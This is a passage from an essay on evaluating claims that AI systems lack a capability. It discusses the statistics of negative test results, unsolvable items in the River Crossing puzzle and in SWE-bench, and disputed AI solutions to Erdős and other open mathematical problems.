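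If the evaluator then checks whether each task is in scope, about 100 of the failures will be, and the same run favours H by a factor of (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or roughly 37,600. Fitelson and Hawthorne get the same number when they compare 100 black ravens with 100 non-black non-ravens, assuming that 90% of ravens would be black if the hypothesis were false. In this example, checking which tasks are in scope strengthens the evidence far more than running more tests would.

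### What the example assumes

The ratios depend on the rival hypothesis, so a failure has no definite weight as evidence for the absence claim until that rival is specified. If H′ were that the system solves 50 of the in-scope tasks, one in-scope failure would favour H by a factor of 2. If H′ were that it solves just one, the ratio would be 1.01.

The example also assumes that the system always gets the same result on the same task and that every task in the relevant pool is equally likely to be drawn. Returning each task to the pool after testing keeps the ratio the same from one test to the next. If the evaluator uses each task only once, the ratios grow as tasks run out, and the 91st in-scope failure refutes H′ outright, because only 90 in-scope tasks fail under H′.

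The least obvious assumption is that the system solves exactly 450 of the out-of-scope tasks under both hypotheses. Evaluators often know the total score instead. Suppose the published total is 450 of the 1,000 tasks. Under H, all 450 solved tasks are outside the scope, while under H′, 440 are outside and 10 are inside. A randomly chosen task then has a 55% chance of being a failure under either hypothesis, so a failure is no evidence for either one if we don't know whether the task is in scope. A failure on a task known to be in scope still favors H by a likelihood ratio of 1.11.

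The standard probabilistic solution to the raven paradox relies on an assumption of this second kind, that the probability of picking a non-black object is the same whether or not all ravens are black. Vranas found that hardly anyone had defended this assumption, and argued that the few defenses fail. For a benchmark, the published score can show whether the corresponding assumption holds.

Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid choosing between such assumptions. For tasks, their result is as follows. Let *f* be the probability that an in-scope task fails if H is false. Let *q* be how many times as likely a random task is to be a success as to be in scope if H is false, and let *r* be the same ratio if H is true. Dividing the likelihood ratio of an in-scope failure by that of an out-of-scope success gives

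*(q − (1 − f)) / (f × r)*.

In the first version of the example, *q* is 4.6, *r* is 4.5 and *f* is 0.9, so the result is 1.11. When the total score is known, *q* falls to 4.5 and the result falls to 1.09. If *q* and *r* are very large and nearly equal, the result is close to 1/*f*. A handful of tests therefore can't eliminate a rival under which the system still fails most in-scope tasks.

### Runs with no successes

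Evaluators often have no specific rival hypothesis in mind and want to know how high the system's success rate could be, given that it failed every test. If the success rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, since any higher rate would make *n* straight failures even less likely.

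The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". By the exact calculation, it takes 59 failures in a row to conclude that the success rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%.

An evaluator who sees no successes in 300 tests may report a success rate below 1% (3/300). But if only a fifth of the items are in scope, only 60 of the failures bear on the in-scope rate, so the upper bound on that rate is 3/60, or 5%. If a fraction *f* of the *n* items is in scope, the bound is about 3/(*f* × *n*). Lowering it to 1% with a fifth of the items in scope would take about 1,500 tests.

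The approximation breaks down when very few items are in scope, but the exact bound still gets weaker as that number falls. If only 3 of the 300 items are in scope, the exact bound is 63%. If the evaluator can't rule out that none of them are, there is no bound. One remedy is to check a random sample of the items for membership and use the lowest in-scope fraction compatible with the result. This addresses the uncertainty about how many items are in scope, which running more tests of unknown membership does not.

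Even the corrected bound covers only in-scope tasks of the kind the test set samples. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standardized cybersecurity test. We can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from standardized sets, and the system may do much better on them.

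### Repeated attempts at the same task

An evaluator can easily reach 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. Whether those trials support a bound of 1% depends on why the attempts failed.

Hosiasson-Lindenbaum describes many urns, each containing one ball that is white or black according to the toss of a coin. If we keep drawing from the same urn, putting the ball back each time, we learn nothing new after the first draw, whereas we learn something new each time we draw from a different urn. Repeated attempts by a model that lacks some fact needed for a task are like draws from a single urn, because the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

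In that case the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound on the share of tasks that the model can solve is about 10%. At the other extreme, if the model had the same small chance of success on every attempt at every task, all 300 trials would count. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between, but a run with no successes can't show where, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count tasks instead of attempts.

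Repeated attempts at one task measure how reliably the system fails that task. If 300 attempts all fail, the system's success rate on that task is probably below 1% under those conditions, but it could still solve every other task in the scope.

### Deciding in advance how many tests are enough

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats negative findings as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator first chooses a threshold *p*₀, then tests whether *k* successes in *n* independent trials are few enough to conclude that the true success rate is below it. A 1% threshold requires 299 trials if the evaluator allows no successes, and 473 if the evaluator allows one.

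Those extra trials can be worth running. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.1%, well below the threshold. It still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, in which case the stricter test would fail to reach the correct conclusion. A test's power is its probability of reaching that conclusion, which is 74% for the stricter test and 92% for the test that allows one success in 473 trials.

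Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluation data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 trials in a row, so 100 trials cannot establish that the rate is below 1%, even if the model fails every one.

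Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After every trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between a harmlessly low success rate and the threshold rate. Suppose these rates are 0.1% and 1%, and the evaluator stops when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the model never succeeds, the test ends after 332 trials, compared with 473 for the fixed test above. They say the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

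Testing many capabilities at once raises the chance that at least one negative finding is wrong. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% error instead of 5%, and the number of failures needed for a 1% threshold rises from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes method, which is less strict because it accounts for how the results rank against one another.

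None of this corrects for scope. The rate in such a test applies to the whole pool of tasks that the trials came from, so if only a fifth of those tasks are in scope, a 1% threshold for in-scope tasks becomes a 0.2% threshold for the pool.

### When finite tests can certify a whole family of tasks

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask more generally when a finite number of tests can establish a claim about a whole family of tasks. They define a capability relative to such a family, and the family plays the same role as the scope of a claim that a system lacks a capability.

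They first consider a model's average performance in several "environments", meaning different sources of tasks. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each of them. In their proof, each environment consists of a single question, and the model's error rate on it is slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the others. The evaluator therefore can't use results on one question to predict results on another. Measuring *m* such environments to within an error of ε takes on the order of *m*/ε² tests, and finding only the worst one is no easier.

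Overlapping environments need fewer tests, because the evaluator can draw tasks from one common pool and reweight the results for each environment. Each result's weight is the task's probability in the environment divided by its probability in the pool. The required number of tests grows with the average squared weight across the pool. If a fifth of the pool is in scope, in-scope tasks have a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 0, so the average squared weight is one fifth of 25, or 5. This is the same factor of five as in the correction to the rule of three.

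Wu and colleagues measure how well the best possible pool can cover all the environments at once with a quantity they call the χ²-radius, *V*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the truth after a number of tests proportional to

*(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²*.

The number of environments now enters only through its logarithm, so an evaluator can cover many similar environments without testing each separately. But calculating the weights requires knowing which tasks belong to which environment. Wu and colleagues assume the evaluator knows the whole task family and leave partly specified families to future work, so their guarantees don't apply to an absence claim whose scope is unclear.

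Their second setting concerns rule-like capabilities, such as getting *every* addition problem right. Here the results are mostly negative. Suppose the inputs are strings of *n* bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them. One model is right on every input, and another is wrong only on a randomly placed block of consecutive inputs. The two models look identical unless a test lands in the block. With 40-bit inputs and a block of 2,001 errors, even 100 million tests would have less than a one in four chance of hitting it.

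A small circuit can behave like the second model, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, so the model is hard to dismiss as too contrived. Wu and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when the evaluator knows that the model is a circuit of limited size and is allowed more tests than it would take to describe the whole circuit. They expect similar results for neural networks.

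The argument also holds with successes and failures swapped. A system that fails on every input looks the same as one that succeeds only in a hidden block, so in general no feasible number of black-box tests can establish the strict claim that a system fails every task in a very large scope. The tests can still show that the system's success rate is low. In the 40-bit example, the hidden successes are about two inputs in a billion, which is below any upper bound an evaluator is likely to report.

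Certification is possible when we know something about how the model's results on different inputs are related. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which determine whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If we know that a model computes *some* parity function, ten random tests have a more than 99.9% chance of exposing a wrong one.

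A failure on one task supports an absence claim more strongly if there is reason to think that a system able to solve one task in the scope could solve many of them. This is plausible for block-stacking puzzles of similar size, where a general method that works on one should work on others. It is less plausible if the system may have memorised the solutions to a few puzzles, because then it could solve those and fail the rest.

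## Impossible test items: the River Crossing puzzle and SWE-bench Verified

A claim about what a system can solve doesn't cover tasks that no system could solve, so failing such a task is no evidence for the claim. Evaluators sometimes count these failures anyway, usually because they don't know the task is impossible. Researchers at Apple did this in 2025 with a river-crossing puzzle. In 2026, OpenAI found that the tests for dozens of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, reject correct answers.

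### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers wanted to raise the difficulty one notch at a time, so they chose four puzzles that each have a size, N:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
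- **Checker Jumping:** swap N red and N blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. The shortest solution has (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange N blocks from one set of stacks into another. The number of moves grows roughly in line with N.
- **River Crossing:** get N pairs of people across a river in a small boat. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and no model had tools. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

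Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was at or near zero beyond a certain size. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concludes that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", which is an absence claim with a very wide scope.

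River Crossing produced the worst results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it usually made an error after about four.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

The pairs in River Crossing are actors and their agents. They all start on the left bank, with a boat that holds *k* people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in the puzzles with two or three pairs, and three in all the larger ones.

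Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a boat for three cannot get more than five pairs across. The original experiment nevertheless included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, give the general condition:

| Boat capacity *k* | Solvable numbers of pairs |
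|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 3 |
| 3 | Up to 5 |
| 4 or more | Any number |

For capacities 2 and 3 the limit is 2*k* − 1. To see why, consider where everyone is after each crossing. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so both banks hold only complete pairs. Now suppose that the boat holds three:

1. All the agents start on the left. The first crossing that puts agents on both banks brings over at most three of them, so at most three pairs are then on the right.
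2. Somebody has to bring the boat back. If agents are to remain on both banks, exactly one pair must return, because two pairs don't fit in the boat. That leaves at most two pairs on the right. (If all the agents on the right return instead, every agent is on the left again, as in step 1.)
3. The next crossing can bring over one pair, which only restores the maximum of three. Otherwise it must bring over all the remaining agents at once.
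4. With six pairs, at least four agents are still on the left at this point, and the boat holds three. The agents can therefore never all get across.

With five pairs, only three agents may be left in step 4, and they just fit in the boat. The same argument for a boat that holds two gives a limit of three pairs.

The argument fails at step 2 if the boat holds four. Two complete pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair to the other side. Since everyone always travels with their partner, no crossing can break the rule. This method gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings.

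Lawsen complains that models scored zero for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle, but does not report how often they recognised one. The Apple researchers kept only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have discarded answers that merely said the puzzle was impossible. The planning benchmark by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues handled this better by treating "no plan exists" as the correct answer to its ten unsolvable tasks.

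### Output limits and the request for a program

Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, but a test can make one impossible by limiting the length of the answer. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. A failure at 13 disks under that limit is as uninformative as a failure on the River Crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-person boat, which has no solution.

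However, most of the models were already failing at nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. His evidence is a replication posted online, in which a model stopped partway, saying that the pattern continues and that it would stop to keep the answer short. This is a reason to read the transcripts before counting failures, but one replication can't show how many of the failures in Apple's data happened this way.

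Small error rates also compound over a long answer. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would finish the 255 moves of the 8-disk puzzle slightly less than half the time, and the 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle about once in 220,000 attempts. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would "collapse" even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, so that it always produced the most probable next token, and it still failed at 8 disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of its attempts at that size. The claim that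 R1 cannot solve the 8-disk puzzle is therefore true only with random sampling switched off.

Lawsen also asked the models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a written list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 had "very high accuracy" and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm statistical result.

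Lawsen's successes show less than they seem to, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models had probably seen the program many times. The Apple researchers had also tried putting the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. Both results are evidence that the models had access to the method and originally failed to carry it out by hand. Lawsen's successes are counterexamples if the claim was about solving the puzzle by any means, but not if it was about executing a long procedure without help.

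Lawsen also objects to the Blocks World test. The prompt that Lawsen quotes told the models to find the *minimum* sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. A model that followed the instruction was attempting a harder task than the one the paper reports results for. The prompt in the revised paper no longer says "minimum".

### Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting 10 times. For River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people.

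The model reliably solved the puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where it also used the most tokens. It did worst with five pairs. The number of pairs was therefore a poor predictor of difficulty.

The puzzles with a boat for four probably don't test the same ability as the original ones. A solver who notices that two pairs can cross and one can return only has to repeat the same two crossings with different names. This takes careful bookkeeping over nearly 200 steps but no search. With a boat for three and more than two pairs, the solver has to separate people from their partners and reunite them later. Five pairs also leave little freedom, since the proof above shows that every solution must reach a position with exactly two pairs on the right and the boat on the left, and then send the last three agents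 across together.

The 100-pair results refute the idea that a reasoning model cannot write out a couple of hundred correct moves, but they are no evidence that it can solve puzzles in which the pairs have to split up. They may be most useful as a comparison with the Tower of Hanoi, where the same model failed on solutions that were not much longer.

It is easy to lose track of which items are solvable, even in a paper that sets out to correct that mistake. In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and his co-authors describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having more solutions and being easier, although by their own condition these puzzles have no solutions. They presumably meant the puzzles with a boat for four.

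The researchers tested whether long answers caused the model's failures on the Tower of Hanoi by having it produce only a few moves per request. Each request started from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. They did worse, and began to struggle at 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

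This is evidence against output length being the main cause. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right across its many short answers. Each request may also have been harder in one respect, since the model had to work out what to do next from a position partway through a solution.

### What remains of Apple's claim

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They said they made the second change because six pairs require a boat that holds four, which alters the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable as a test of planning. This is also a fair objection to the 100-pair successes. They do not mention that the River Crossing puzzles they removed, which used a boat that holds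 three, have no solution.

They argue that the change leaves their main finding intact, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. This argument is correct but limited. Dropping the impossible puzzles removes some apparent support for the claim but doesn't refute it, and the failures on solvable puzzles still count. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, so neither impossibility nor the token limit can explain why a model fails there.

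The remaining evidence is narrow, though. Besides the trivial one-pair case, the original design has only four solvable River Crossing puzzles, those with two, three, four and five pairs. A model that failed all 25 attempts at one of them could still have a success rate of up to 11% on it (the 95% upper bound). The Apple researchers also suspect that the models had seen few examples of the larger puzzles in training, in which case the failures would partly reflect unfamiliarity.

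Gemini 2.5 Pro also seems to be an exception to the finding. Dellibarda Varela et al. report that the model had little trouble with a two-person boat, whatever the number of pairs, which presumably includes the three-pair puzzle. One claim that still holds is that *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini mostly fail River Crossing puzzles with three to five pairs when they must write out every move without tools*.

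The researchers deliberately excluded tools because they wanted to study how models reason, and programs that solve these puzzles are so common that a model could reproduce one. They compare this to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand even though software could do them instantly. This is a reasonable test condition, provided that anyone who repeats the conclusion also says that the models had no tools.

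Their second argument for excluding tools is weaker. They ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a series of steps by itself could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Lawsen's results count against this argument, at least for simple code, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a working program for a puzzle far larger than any it could solve without code.

Newer models do much better on at least one of the four kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two-thirds of the planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, which include Blocks World puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models in Apple's study failed completely at 30 blocks. The general claim that reasoning models can't solve large planning problems is therefore out of date, even if it was true of the models of early 2025.

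The failures that remain on easy tasks are mostly occasional. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about text and images, grouped into families of four similar questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and a whole family of questions. It would be wrong to say that these models cannot answer such questions, although they are not fully reliable.

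### SWE-bench Verified

A short proof separates the solvable River Crossing puzzles from the impossible ones. Most benchmarks have no such proof, so evaluators must rely on expert judgement. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix. It then changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

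Many of these tests were written by the people who originally fixed the problem, to check their own fix, so a test may depend on a detail that the description never mentions. OpenAI knew about this risk when it created the benchmark in 2024, so it had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound.

The results of a second audit are in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which appeared in February. The auditors chose the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

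- **49 tasks** had tests that enforce details of the original fix. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- **26 tasks** had tests for something the description leaves out. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the repair of two others.
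- **7 tasks** had other faults.

If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible, the highest achievable score is 83.6% (418 of 500). The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A model with that score would have solved nearly 97% of the sound tasks if it had failed every faulty one, so concluding that it couldn't fix a fifth of the bugs would have been a serious mistake.

The ceiling isn't strict, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in version 4.1 of the software, so it had evidently learned about the later change in training. If all 31 tasks are among the 82, a system that solved them and all the sound ones would score 89.8%.

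The ceiling might also be lower than 83.6% for a programmer who has *not* seen the answers. The calculation treats the other 362 tasks as solvable because o3 solved them consistently, but o3 may have memorized some of the fixes. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks.

No solver can get six pairs across the river in a boat that holds three. A faulty programming task, however, may be impossible for someone who has only the description but easy for someone who remembers the original fix. Success or failure on such a task is therefore poor evidence of whether a system has programming ability.

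After the audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Engineers found 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200. The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases.

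Models can pass some of the "broken" tasks. They had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the maximum would be 70% if every broken task were impossible. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, but counting those as passable only raises the maximum to about 75% to 77%. Models must therefore have also passed some of the tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions, either by guessing the missing detail or by remembering it.

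### The bias from auditing only failures

The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with. This was an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it limits what the results can show.

The 59.4% figure applies only to those 138 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and their share of a model's failures depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model solves none of the 82 faulty tasks and half of the 418 sound ones. It has 291 failures, 28% of them on faulty tasks. A better model that also solves none of the faulty tasks but solves 95% of the sound ones has only about 103 failures, 80% of them on faulty tasks. The benchmark can therefore provide decent evidence that a weak model lacks some ability, but almost none that a strong model does.

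More seriously, an audit of failures can only raise a score. It can find correct solutions that the tests rejected, but not wrong solutions that the tests accepted, since those are counted as successes. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks. If we drop the 82 faulty tasks and assume that it failed them all, its score rises from 80% to 95.7%. But if lenient tests had accepted 20 incomplete fixes, the correct score would be 90.9%.

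This possibility is realistic. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI also looked for lenient tests. These were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

Auditing a model's failures can only remove evidence that it lacks a capability, so a developer who wants to show that its model is capable will be tempted to audit only those. A critic who wants to show the opposite will be tempted to audit only the successes, since that can only remove counterexamples. Evaluators can avoid both biases by auditing a random sample of all the tasks and hiding from the reviewers whether the model passed.

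The SWE-Bench Pro audit partly did this. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks in the dataset. The engineers then judged each one from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the model's attempts. But they didn't review the tasks the filter had passed, so the audit didn't measure how many faults the filter missed.

A benchmark can also have this bias from the start, if its makers select questions that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers designed to be too hard for the best models of the time. Questions with wrong official answers easily pass this kind of selection, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published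 research contradicts about 30% of the official answers. Ríos blames the way the makers selected the questions. Wrong answer keys do more damage than impossible puzzles, because a model that knows the subject may do worse on those questions than one that guesses.

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index of model capabilities with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

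## Erdős problems: successes on problems that may not have been open

"AI systems cannot solve open mathematical problems" is an absence claim about problems that nobody has solved. An AI system's failures are weak evidence for the claim, because good mathematicians have failed at the same problems and no human expert can serve as a positive control. The successes are the results to check, since any one of them refutes the claim if the problem was open.

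Many of the disputed successes are on questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left thousands of them in papers and letters, some important and some obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports totals of 565 solved and 652 open as of August 2026.

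### The ten problems of October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature. When he asked about an Erdős problem, the response was that there was a reference. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

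According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post has since disappeared. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" on the site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

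All ten solutions were already in the literature, so the successes were outside the scope of the absence claim and could not refute it. They don't support it either, because Sawhney and Sellke were looking for references to solutions, which exist only for problems somebody has already solved. Nothing they found this way could have counted against the claim. Hempel gives a similar example, in which someone tests whether sodium salts burn yellow by holding pure ice, which contains no sodium, in a flame.

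A few days later, Olson (2025) drew a stronger conclusion in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writing that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". Taken as a general claim, this would mean that language models can only repeat mathematics that people have already done. But ChatGPT had told Sawhney that it was giving him a reference, and it was Weil who presented the solutions as new.

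The episode refuted a different claim, that language models can't find published solutions that specialists have missed. Bloom, who maintains the list, hadn't known about any of the ten solutions. Finding such solutions is useful because a paper can settle an Erdős problem in unfamiliar terms without mentioning Erdős.

### Showing that a problem was open

Calling a problem open means claiming that no earlier work solves it. This is also a universal claim, so no search can prove it, though finding one old paper with a solution would refute it. Every counterexample to "AI cannot solve open problems" therefore depends on someone having searched for an earlier solution without finding one.

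On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price, both hobbyists in their early 20s, had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. This was a better test than the October episode, because Barreto and Price had asked for a proof and the problem could have turned out to be open.

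By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He said the solution was in the spirit of the problem, which users of the site had needed to reconstruct. To the best of his knowledge it was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. Anyone who accepts the result on all these points has a counterexample to the strict absence claim.

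How far to trust an unsuccessful literature search depends on how many people have worked on the problem. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four problems and found old solutions to nine more, so nine of the 13 problems settled had not been open. Bloom's listing was therefore weak evidence that a problem was open, at least for the problems that were easiest for AI systems to settle.

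Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. An evaluator who introduced each problem as unsolved would probably have recorded more failures, and might have attributed them to the mathematics rather than to the prompt.

### Keeping a record of AI contributions

Tao started a public page to track what AI systems had contributed to the Erdős problems. It sorts contributions into new solutions, old solutions that a model found, partial results, and formalisations, which are proofs translated into a language that a computer can check. AI tools helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved in the months after October 2025, but most of this help was literature search, according to Scientific American.

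In May 2026, a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems. The nine were formal statements, and *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, finds that they cover seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open. The answer to problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading remains open.

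Tao warned in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of this kind does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that he listed four flaws: companies announce successes and not failures, they often don't disclose costs, nobody knows how much the human users guided the model, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature. Bloom had also criticised the use of his own site as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

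One success disproves the strict absence claim however many failures go unreported, but those failures matter for claims about how *often* a system succeeds. When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, it had also tried other major problems without success, according to a comment by its researcher Noam Brown quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Readers could not work out a success rate without knowing how many other problems it had tried.

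### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The 1946 conjecture concerns how many pairs of *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

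Larger results followed over the next six months:

- **July:** Levent Alpöge published an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it.
- **August:** OpenAI's ten results solved problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.
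- **October:** OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.
- **November:** Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with Claude. It says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and had been open since 1859.

By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The claim that AI systems cannot solve open problems is therefore false, as is the weaker claim that they can solve only obscure ones.

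AI systems also succeed in ways other than finding counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results. The zeta function result is a general proof.

A claim about what AI can do *without human help* needs different evidence. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises an account in which Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore a poor counterexample to a claim about autonomous work, though it is the most famous result on the list.

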